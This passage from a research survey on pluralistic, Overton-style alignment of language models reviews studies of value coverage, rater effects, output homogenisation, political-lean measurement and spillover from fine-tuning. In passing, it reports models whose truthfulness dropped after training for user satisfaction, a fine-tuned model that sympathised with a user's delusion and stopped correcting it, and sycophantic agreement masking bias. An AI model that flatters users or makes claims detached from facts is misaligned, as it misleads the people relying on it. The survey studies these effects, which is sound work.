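Zhang and colleagues gave their survey prompts to 21 models to measure how often views are missing. On average, 15% of sets of four sampled answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one with survival values. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values. Mixing answers from many models wasn't enough either, because all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values.

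A simple prompt helped much more. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and with a survival answer to 53%. The models could evidently express these values but rarely did so by default.

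Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn people's preferences from such data. Prompting, SFT, DPO and GRPO all did poorly at moving a model towards each of the four kinds of value when they used ordinary candidate sets, even those in PRISM, which they call the most diverse open preference dataset. All four methods did substantially better with the new sets, and sets from one model worked better than independent samples from 21 models.

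Community Alignment, a public dataset collected with the same technique, contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the five survey countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, and 44% of the judgements include a written explanation.

This dataset still has gaps for Overton-style training. In the test on survey prompts, 40% of the new sets had no traditional answer. The dataset also lacks a list of the reasonable views on each question, because it records which answer each person preferred. A developer could try to build that list from the explanations, but a group of ten raters has only a 40% chance of including someone with a view that 5% of people hold.

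### Fair statements and the people who judge them

A dataset can contain a view and still state it badly. ValuePrism's annotators judged whether each entry was relevant and well written, but nobody asked whether a person who cares about the value it describes would put it that way.

The risk is greater when a model answers as a member of a group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied their candidate answers by giving a small uncensored model instructions such as "Answer as someone who votes for the Republican party". The answers do differ, but some may be caricatures. Raters scored each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, so the scores don't measure whether Republicans would recognise their own opinions in the answers.

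The people who hold a view are the best judges of whether a statement of it is fair. For an answer about car-free streets, a developer could ask delivery drivers to rate the sentences about deliveries, then rewrite the ones the drivers reject. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that a position stereotypically attributed to a group shouldn't get credit unless people in the group support it.

### How much the choice of raters changes the model

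Ali and colleagues also tested what happens when different people supply the ratings. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts. They then fine-tuned seven open models on parts of this data and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and emotional awareness. The study didn't measure how many views an answer covers, so it is only indirect evidence about Overton-style training.

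The groups rated the same answers differently, but the gaps in percentage points are smaller than the reported figures, which compare odds. Ali and colleagues report that Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher than white participants did. At that odds ratio, if half of the white participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, 59% of Black participants would agree. Likewise, with the reported 18% difference in toxicity ratings between men and women, if half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, 45% of the men would agree.

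Models trained on different groups' ratings also differed modestly. Training on liberals' ratings gave an emotional awareness score 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on white participants' ratings gave a score 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's. These results show that the choice of raters affects the model, but not that one group's ratings are better, because a higher emotional awareness score may only mean that the group's standard for emotional awareness is closer to GPT-4o-mini's.

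A few raters can't represent a whole group. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Recruiting was also difficult. Ali and colleagues aimed for political balance, but 54% of their participants leaned liberal and 19% leaned conservative.

### Rating scales, disagreement and training method

The way Ali and colleagues processed the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used:

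| Design choice | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One rater, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |
| Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together | DPO | −0.159 |
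| | GRPO | −0.020 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale. Part of that difference may be because the five-point version had more data, since the two-point version dropped every neutral rating.

Keeping every rating worked 53% better than a majority vote, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging also removes the disagreement, and it did almost as well, so the problem may be the majority vote itself. Each answer had about three raters, and three people using a five-point scale often choose three different points (48% of the time if ratings are spread evenly). Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which would explain why a majority vote did little better than one random rater. The unanimous version had little data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, which would have left only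 about 260.

Averaging the ratings in Overton-style data could do harm that a toxicity score doesn't detect. If half the raters give an answer a 5 and the other half give it a 1, the average is 3, the same as if every rater were neutral. Only the individual ratings show that people disagree, so it makes sense to collect ratings on a fine scale and store each one separately, along with who gave it.

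DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO and raised emotional awareness about three times as much (0.084 against 0.029). We can infer little about OP-GRPO from this, because the training data were people's ratings of a fixed set of answers, which suits DPO. GRPO needs a score for every new answer, which OP-GRPO gets from software.

### How much data the known methods used

| Project | Number of items | What one item is | Purpose |
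|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 132 | An answer that people wrote and checked | Neutral answers |
| Phan and colleagues | About 1,000 | A prompt, with a model to score the replies | Even treatment of left and right |
| Bakker and colleagues | 2,355 | A model-written statement that people rated highly | Agreement within a group |
| Ali and colleagues | 5,475 for each quality | One person's rating of one answer | Less toxic, more emotionally aware answers |
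| Fu and colleagues | 16,000, then 12,000 | A model-written answer, then a situation with its reference views | Coverage |
| Zhang and colleagues | 233,319 | A comparison between answers | Learning preferences that differ between people |

The examples in this table carry different amounts of information, so the counts don't show that neutral answers need 132 examples and coverage needs 28,000. A written answer shows the model which views to include, how to word them and how long to make the reply. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, and a choice among four at most two. A choice among four can also count as one comparison or as three, since the chosen answer beats each of the others.

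In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to the prompts, and a scorer grades them. If the model writes eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one pass through the data gives 8,000 scored answers. The prompts are easy to obtain, but the developer needs a scorer that can accurately judge answers nobody has seen before. In Phan and colleagues' method, the scorer was Gemini, which relied partly on anchor answers it had written itself.

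Totals can also hide repetition. ValuePrism's 97,700 values include only about 4,200 different ones. Fu and colleagues say the dataset has 218,000 situations, but that is the number of values, rights and duties. There are a seventh as many situations. Ali and colleagues' 5,475 ratings for each quality cover 1,761 answers. Extra ratings of the same answer show how much people disagree about it, but they don't add new views.

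The money and time needed per item vary just as much. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 in total, or 22 cents per rating. Drafting 132 neutral answers at the pace of Hoffmann's team would take 44 to 88 hours, not including checking. That many were enough to make PaLM 2 more neutral on new topics, which suggests that the form of a balanced answer can be taught with fairly little work. Finding out which views people hold on each new question is separate work, and more examples of the same form don't reduce it.

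## Whether such training makes answers more alike

A model that learns to list several views may end up giving everyone the same list. Answers can be alike in three ways, and each takes a different comparison to detect:

- Within one answer, several of the listed views may be one view in different words.
- Across repeated answers from one model, everyone who asks a question may get the same views.
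- Across models, people who use different chatbots may get the same views.

The uniqueness reward in OP-GRPO acts only on the first kind. Homogenisation usually means the second or third.

### Higher coverage with less variety

Suppose there are eight reasonable views on car-free streets, and compare three imaginary models. The first picks two views at random for each answer. The second always lists the same five views in the same order. The third also lists five, but picks and orders them at random each time. This is the average share of the eight views that appear in at least one answer:

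| Number of answers | Two random views | The same five views | Five random views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 58% | 63% | 95% |
| 4 | 68% | 63% | 98% |
| 10 | 94% | 63% | over 99% |

Training that turned the first model into the second would raise its OvertonScore from 0.25 to 0.63, because the score is calculated from one answer per question. But if ten residents each asked once and compared answers, they would find five views in total instead of seven or eight. The third model has the same OvertonScore as the second without this loss.

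Two answers have to overlap only when their coverage is high. If each covers a share *c* of the views, they must have at least 2*c* − 1 of the views in common, which is a quarter of them at a coverage of 0.63, 80% at 0.9, and all of them at 1. The chatbots on OvertonBench covered about 0.4 of the views, so two of their answers could have none in common. Even a model with perfect coverage could vary the order of the views and the space it gives each one.

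Training can still settle on one list, because it amplifies small differences in reward. If a reward model happens to score one order of the same views slightly higher than another, that order can become the usual one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that such arbitrary differences occur. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions and found that reward models agreed with people much less when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, since similar answers leave less variation to predict.

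A coverage reward also doesn't prevent answers from becoming more alike. It scores each answer separately, so the model isn't penalized for giving the same answer every time. Once all the answers in a GRPO group get the same reward, the reward gives the model no training signal to add the views it leaves out.

### Repeated answers after ordinary post-training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this kind of sameness through the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. Its developers published a copy of the model from each stage. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, and used sentence embeddings to measure how far apart in meaning the answers were. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

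| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's SFT data came from two teacher models, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct model started from the Think model after SFT and regained some of the variety that model had lost, which suggests that broad data helps. The two versions also had different numbers of rounds of SFT, so the difference in data may not fully explain the result. Still, it is a reason for caution about Overton-style training, since Fu and colleagues took all their SFT answers from one teacher.

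On questions from PRISM, many of which concern values, the Think model's answers lost 78% of their variety. This measure can't show whether the model lost most of its views, because answers also become more alike when training combines views that used to appear separately, as Lake and colleagues found in Llama 2.

Karouzos and colleagues also used an entailment model to compare each model's answers to PRISM questions. The Think model's answers still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct model's did so less. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different positions or incoherence.

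They conclude that developers can't restore variety at inference time alone. Their evidence is weak, because the main change they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning before it answered, and they didn't try asking it for different answers.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions from real chats, 50 times each. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with unrelated answers scoring between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models.

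Some of the overlaps were word for word. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page. Someone who asks a second chatbot may therefore get an answer much like the first.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question will be fairly similar. Using many of the same model responses, they measured pairs that answered the same question with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models seem to repeat ideas,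 but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

The critics also point out that *Artificial Hivemind* has no human baseline. Its best-known example is the prompt to write a metaphor about time. When the critics tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 answers compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity and might choose it about as often as the models do.

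*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* has a human baseline for three other tasks: thinking of unusual uses for an object, naming unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The researchers took two equally large samples of human responses and checked how much of the first sample had a close match in the second. They then replaced the second sample with responses from each of five models:

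| Share of human responses with a close match | Unusual uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 50% | 55% | 53% |

The models' responses were almost always within the human range, but they clustered near its centre and missed more of the unusual responses. Each added model helped less than the one before, and all the models combined still matched fewer human responses than one sample of people did.

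Neither study shows that post-training caused the similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* leaves the cause open and mentions shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* tested only post-trained models. Both also deal largely with creative tasks, where people's responses may vary more than their views on a public issue.

OvertonBench gives a rough check of how alike models' answers are on contested questions. One model's answer covered about 40% of the views, and eight models' answers together covered 69%. The eight would have covered 98% if each had covered a random 40%, and only 40% if they had all covered the same views. So the models shared many of the views they covered, but not all. The true overlap may be greater, because the ratings are noisy and a view has more chances to be counted as covered by mistake across eight answers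 than in one.

### The missing test of Overton-style training

None of this work compares a model before and after Overton-style training. Fu and colleagues' main results come from scoring one answer at a time, so they don't show whether the trained model is closer to the second imaginary model, which repeats one list, or to the third.

The evidence is limited and mixed. The sample answer about video games covers values, then rights, then duties. If answers always follow that order, hurried readers may not reach the duties. However, Olmo 3 kept 93% of its variety when its developers used only reinforcement learning. They mostly rewarded tasks such as mathematics and programming, so a coverage reward could have a different effect.

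A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A developer could sample 16 answers to each question from the prompted model, the model after SFT and the model after reinforcement learning, then report for each model the coverage of a single answer, the coverage of all 16 together, and how often the views come in the same order. The developer would need to count views and not just compare embeddings, because two answers in the form "Some people... Others..." can score as very similar even if they contain different views.

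One version of the prompted model should be asked for variety, though asking may not help much. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety across all the models' metaphors rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### Training that aims for varied answers

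Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models to produce a range of answers instead of one preferred answer. Their dataset, Spectrum Suite, draws on more than 40 sources and includes survey answers, ratings by individual annotators, collections of similar texts such as poems, and random draws from numerical distributions.

Each training sequence has a description of a task followed by many outputs from it in random order. A sequence might describe a survey about car-free streets and then give one resident's answers to a series of questions. With *z* for the description, *x* for an optional input such as a question, and *y* for an output, the loss is

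$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid z,x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{j-1},y_{j-1},x_j)$$

Only the outputs count towards the loss. The model predicts the first output from only the description and any input, so its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the distribution in the data. If residents split 50/30/20 among three views, a model that predicts 50/30/20 has an average loss of 1.03, while one that puts 90% on the most popular view and 5% on each of the others has a loss of 1.55. For later outputs, the model can use the earlier ones to infer what kind of person or source produced them.

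The researchers applied this to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then asked for 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with many valid answers, and separately compared the models' probabilities with real distributions, mostly of people's opinions and ratings. These are averages over the three models:

| | Different valid answers, description only | Different valid answers, with three examples | Distance from the real distribution |
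|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Ordinary post-training | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |

The base models wrote varied answers but often failed to do the task without examples. The ordinary post-trained models usually did the task but repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning mostly avoided both problems, although its models did worse than ordinary post-trained ones on general capability tests and often ignored specific requirements such as "in five words".

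The choice of data seems to have mattered more than the unusual loss. When the loss counted only the first output in each sequence, which is close to ordinary SFT, the models still gave 37.9 different valid answers from a description alone. Models trained on tasks that mostly have one right answer gave 12.7, compared with 21.8 for models trained on the same amount of varied data. So SFT on varied examples doesn't have to make answers more alike.

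Spectrum Tuning aims at distributional pluralism, so someone who asks the tuned model a question once may still get only one view. But a developer could adapt the idea for Overton-style answers by training on several good answers to each question. These would present the views in different orders and, where a short answer can't fit every view, include different ones. The main experiments in *Spectrum Tuning* don't test this.

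Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, take another approach. They keep the usual reward but add a penalty when the mix of perspectives across answers strays from a target, *q*, that the developer sets. If *p* is the mix that ordinary reward training would produce, the best solution is

$$p^*(s)\propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). If ordinary training gave a 90/8/2 split and the target was 50/30/20, α = 0.5 would give about 75/17/7.

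In practice, Dierking and colleagues measure the mix across all the prompts on a topic, because measuring it for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by favouring tradition on half the questions and change on the other half, while giving everyone who asks a particular question the same answer. Their two preliminary experiments moved models closer to the target but didn't involve Overton-style answers.

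### Whether a standard list narrows public debate

The argument against giving everyone a standard list is that nobody sees the views it leaves out. Suppose 5% of residents think streets should close to cars only at weekends, and 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the issue. If the chatbot gives each person one opinion, chosen in proportion to how many residents hold it, about 50 people read the case for weekend closures. If it gives everyone the same list of five views and omits this one, nobody does. When different chatbots give similar lists, asking another one doesn't help much. Readers may also assume a neat list is complete, which they are less likely to do with a single opinion.

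The reply is that people read answers one at a time. A reader of the list sees five views, while a reader of a sampled opinion sees one and can't tell what the other 999 people read. If the list includes weekend closures, all 1,000 people read about them.

The reply is right about the individual reader, but it doesn't help the people whose view is missing. Varying the list would help them and do little harm to anyone else. If the chatbot picked five of the eight views at random for each reader, about 625 of the 1,000 would read about weekend closures, and everyone would still get five views. But some readers would miss a view held by half the city, so it would be sensible to always include the most common views and vary the rest.

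Studies of people writing with AI give some support to the worry that such training makes answers more alike. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* summarises three from 2024. Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas. Padmakumar and He, whose study is closest to public debate, found less variety in argumentative essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early post-trained model.

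A chatbot that gives each reader only one view may also do harm by pushing people towards whichever view they happened to get. Fu and colleagues cite studies by Krügel and colleagues and by Jakesch and colleagues in which opinionated models influenced people's own judgements.

The effect on readers also depends on what the answers replace. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Wright and colleagues in which 27 models produced a significantly narrower set of claims than a basic web search. That suggests people who would otherwise have read widely would see a narrower range of claims, but someone who would have opened only the first search result might still find more views in an Overton-style answer.

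None of these studies gave people Overton-style answers, so they can't show whether a list of views would make people's writing more alike or give them more views to choose from. An experiment could give everyone in one group of writers the same five views, a second group five views that vary from person to person, and a third group one opinion each, then count the different views in each group's essays.

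## Whether such training shifts a model's default positions

A model trained to set out several views on car-free streets may still pick the same side as before when a survey makes it choose. Its default position can mean the option it picks in such a survey, the side its ordinary text favours, or how often that text takes a side at all. Overton-style training aims to make the text take sides less often. Whether it also changes which side the model favours is a separate question, and many tests can't distinguish the two effects.

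### How one measure can move without the others

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, show models statements from the political left and right, and label each reply as agreeing (*A*), disagreeing (*D*) or neutral (*N*). For the statements of one side, *d*, the score is

$$\text{Bias}_d=\frac{A-D}{A+D+N}$$

The overall score is half the difference between the right and left scores, and runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In this invented example, the replies to right-wing statements mirror those to left-wing ones:

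| | Agrees with left-wing statements | Disagrees | Neutral | Overall score | Score if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| After training | 6% | 2% | 92% | −0.04 | −0.50 |

The measured bias fell by nine tenths, but when the model takes a side, it still chooses the left three times out of four. A model that agrees with every statement scores zero, so a sycophantic model also counts as unbiased under this formula.

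Faulborn and colleagues applied the score to 11 models, using 89 statements in 30 wordings. Post-trained models generally leaned further left than base models, but the scores often changed with the wording. The researchers also discarded about a third of the replies because their classifier wasn't confident about the stance. Hedged replies are probably the hardest to classify, so the results may mostly describe replies that took a clear side.

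Current chatbots also differ in how readily they take sides. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots Swedish writing tasks on 107 policy proposals and collected 148,302 replies. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, while ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text. A score averaged over all replies could place ChatGPT nearer the centre even if it leaned the same way as the others whenever it took a side.

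When a model becomes more willing to take sides, its opinions can also appear to have changed. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from coastal American states and another to name Southern teams, using about 100 one-line answers for each. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative, but both changed in similar ways, with no clear direction. Both often rated their support for the immigration agency ICE at 0 out of 9, while the original model gave 5. Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original usually denied having any. Some of the change may also be noise, because the copies' explanations of their ratings were often incoherent.

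### Balanced text with partisan structure inside

*The Neutral Mask* looks for partisanship in a model's internal activity that doesn't show in its text. It uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The probe reads the model's internal activity on a prompt and gives the prompt a partisan score. The study compared these scores for the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 prompts about politics, history, science and everyday life.

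The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and its text often took a side. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The post-trained model's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, and it described the same policy neutrally. Five internal features linked to partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were sometimes active in the base model but never in the post-trained one.

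The study then amplified some of these features. The base model's text became partisan. With the anti-Biden feature amplified, for example, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke". The post-trained model kept writing neutral descriptions. *The Neutral Mask* concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the text the model writes.

"Disconnects" may be too strong a word, because in earlier work with the same probe, pushing the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction made it write partisan text. Amplifying a single feature moved the partisan score by at most 1.5, while a push of the same strength along the whole direction moved it by 12. The post-trained model is still clearly more resistant than the base model, which responded even to the single-feature push.

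The evidence comes from one model with ordinary post-training, and an Overton-style reward might affect a model's internals differently. The probe was also fitted to the post-trained version, which makes the base model's scores hard to interpret. The post-trained model's average score of 0.17 is on the Republican side, but about two thirds of it is a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used in the analysis, so the score doesn't show a right-wing lean.

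*The Neutral Mask* also suggests why surveys find a left-wing lean in models whose text looks balanced. An agree-or-disagree question leaves no room for balance, so the lean may come from the format. This explains why a model takes a side, but not why it so often takes the same one. Forced answers are still useful to developers because some users will insist that the model pick a side.

### Policy preferences and the value of lives

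Phan and colleagues ran two forced-choice tests before and after Political Consistency Training (PCT), their method for training models to treat left and right evenly. In the first, Qwen3-14B chose between pairs of American policies from a set of 136. From these choices, they estimated how much the model favoured each policy, then placed the model on an axis with 38 politicians and party platforms, whose preferences another model had simulated. The axis is the direction along which those 38 differ most and accounts for 76.6% of the variation among them.

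| | Position on the main axis |
|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | −11.6 |
| Joe Biden | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B with PCT | −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney | +9.5 |
| Ted Cruz | +10.6 |

The paper's main text says that training made the model's preferences more centrist, while a caption says that the model stayed in the same range. The data support the main text. The model moved 3.1 points, more than a third of the way to zero, though it remained on the Democratic side. The appendix gives no margin of error, so it is unclear how much the position would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

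Even this test partly measures how willing a model is to choose. Claude sometimes refused, and the method counted each refusal as an even split between the two policies, so some of Claude's apparent moderation may be reluctance to answer.

The second test asked the model to trade off outcomes for different numbers of people, such as members of two religions. The researchers used the choices to estimate how many people in one group the model treated as equal in value to a fixed number in a reference group. They report the average distance from equality on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into ratios:

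| Category | Reference group | Typical gap before PCT | After PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 38-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 28-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Religion | Atheists | 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Public figures | The model itself | 35-fold | 15-fold |

Before training, Qwen valued every non-white group far below white people. The spread of its racial valuations was 0.63 on the logarithmic scale, almost exactly what it would be if the model valued the four non-white groups equally and only white people differently. The large spread therefore comes from the contrast between white people and everyone else, and it is worth checking whether that contrast persists when the wording changes. The narrowing after training is still notable because the test is so different from the training.

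These results apply only partly to Overton-style training. PCT rewards a model for arguing one side on request, and refusals on Anthropic's even-handedness test fell from 4% to 0%. A model trained to present several views might instead become less willing to choose. The closest comparison is Rozado's DepolarizingGPT, which also scored near the centre on forced-choice tests.

### When training on one topic moves another

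A developer can't write examples for every contested question, so the training has to generalise. Ideally, the model would learn to present several views on new topics without picking up any slant in the examples.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on right-leaning answers about one topic, such as crime or race, and found that the models' stances on other topics also moved right.

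To find the cause, the researchers compared left-tuned and right-tuned versions of each model and looked for neurons, the individual units in its layers, that behaved differently. About 4% of neurons differed whatever the training topic was. When the researchers copied the activity of these "general political neurons" from a right-tuned model into the original, the original's answers moved right on all topics. Their remedy, InhibitFT, keeps these neurons fixed while fine-tuning the rest of the model.

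For Llama 3.1 8B, InhibitFT lowered the average spillover score from 0.63 to 0.42, a reduction of about a third. Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%, which appears to be the absolute drop of 0.21 expressed as a percentage. The relative reduction varied widely by training topic, from roughly half for crime to 8% for science. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help.

The test prompts asked for answers with a political leaning, and the judge could label them only left or right. The results therefore show which way the models leaned but not whether they would have taken a side without being asked to. It is also unclear whether InhibitFT would suit Overton-style training. The developer wants the habit of giving several views to spread to other topics, and freezing neurons that affect every political topic might prevent that too.

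Those training answers were all openly one-sided, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used subtler data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions answered in dry academic prose, using right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of the answers. The right-leaning and left-leaning versions moved the model in the expected directions on unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment. Fifty workplace answers that emphasised structural causes and the affected employee's perspective moved it left almost as much as the left-leaning economics data did. A forced-choice version of the test gave similar results, so the judge's bias doesn't explain them.

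The balanced version, the most relevant one here, ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues infer that their balanced answers still carried right-coded implications. But they report changes relative to the original model, so if GPT-4.1 started on the left, as most models do in such tests, the shift could also have been towards the centre.

They also tested some precautions. Rewriting the economics answers in the usual ChatGPT style weakened the spillover. When they mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data, the shift caused by the left-leaning answers halved, and the right-leaning answers caused a significant shift in only 2 of 10 categories. Putting five training examples in the original model's prompt often showed the direction of the shift before training, but fine-tuning produced some large shifts that did not appear in this test.

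### Truthfulness and questions with a settled answer

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models trained to prefer true statements also favor one political side. They trained models of three sizes on each of four sets of facts and falsehoods, after removing the few political items. Each model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of 12 cases, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average.

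The lean depended on the topic. It was strong on labour unions, for example, but reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues checked for misleading word patterns, which explained the lean in only one of the four datasets, and they leave the cause open. Some left-leaning statements, such as those on climate change, may contain more accurate claims than their right-leaning counterparts. The study tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with them would write. Still, a developer who adds a reward for accuracy to a reward for coverage should check the model's lean topic by topic.

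Overton-style training could create the opposite problem by teaching a model to treat settled questions as open. There is little evidence on this because the main projects avoided such questions. Hoffmann and colleagues left them out, so their results can't show whether the trained model would give "a false impression of parity", which Wikipedia's neutrality policy warns against.

Phan and colleagues list false balance among 38 forms of manipulation in their judge's guidelines, and say that their method maintains consensus positions. However, the 50 topic pairs in their main test include no questions with settled answers. Also, their reward for open questions is highest midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. If the right-leaning answer on climate change cast doubt on the science, an answer at the midpoint would cast some doubt on it too.

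A few studies of other kinds of training suggest what to look for. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety written in the style of a wellness magazine. Its score for pushing back on users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user asked about a 5G tower that was supposedly causing intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the user, while the fine-tuned one mostly sympathised. The training answers were accurate, so their tone must have caused the drop. The measured tone of Overton-style answers ("Some people think... Others...") might also weaken corrections, though nobody appears to have tested this.

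*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for three models without balance training. None of them switched to false balance when a user expressed scepticism about established science, and Llama even used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. A judge that scored the answers from 0 to 3 detected almost none of this change, so a test for added hedging needs a finer measure.

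Such a test also has to use free text. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after preference training for immediate user satisfaction. The association between the facts the model had seen and the claims it made fell from 0.58 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Its multiple-choice answers suggested that it could still largely identify the truth, so a test using only multiple choice would have missed most of the problem.

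### Whether there is a neutral position to aim for

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no political position is neutral, which would mean that a model moving from −8.1 to −5.0 becomes "more centrist" without becoming neutral. They argue that moderate views are political positions too, and that saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. In their view, the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be sure of the developer's intentions.

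Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. These include refusing to answer, labelling an answer as biased, and making sure users can choose among models with different leanings. Another, "reasonable pluralism", is closely related to Overton pluralism. They consider it useful and fair, and say it leaves users in control, but they warn that it can overload readers and give less credible views equal standing.

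The argument counts against a developer's claim that a model has no position, but it doesn't show that all leans are equally good. A developer can still measure how far the model's positions are from those of a chosen population, or how evenly its answers satisfy people on different sides.

The choice of comparison population matters a great deal. Zero on Phan and colleagues' axis lies about halfway between Biden and Romney, so a model's score on it reveals little about where the model stands in Swedish politics. When Bruinsma and colleagues compared the six chatbots with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, the Social Democrats came out closest to all six. That result is tentative because none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

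A midpoint can also be unpopular. If 80% of residents want a car-free street outside a school, a position halfway between support and opposition differs from what most of them want. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest developers could instead aim for the preferences of a representative citizens' assembly. An Overton-style answer doesn't have to pick a midpoint.

### A test to run before and after training

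A developer could check for all of these changes as follows:

1. **Compare four models.** These are the original model, the original with an explicit prompt, the trained model, and a control trained on the same number of non-political answers of similar length. The control is necessary because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on that popular political quiz whether or not the data was political.
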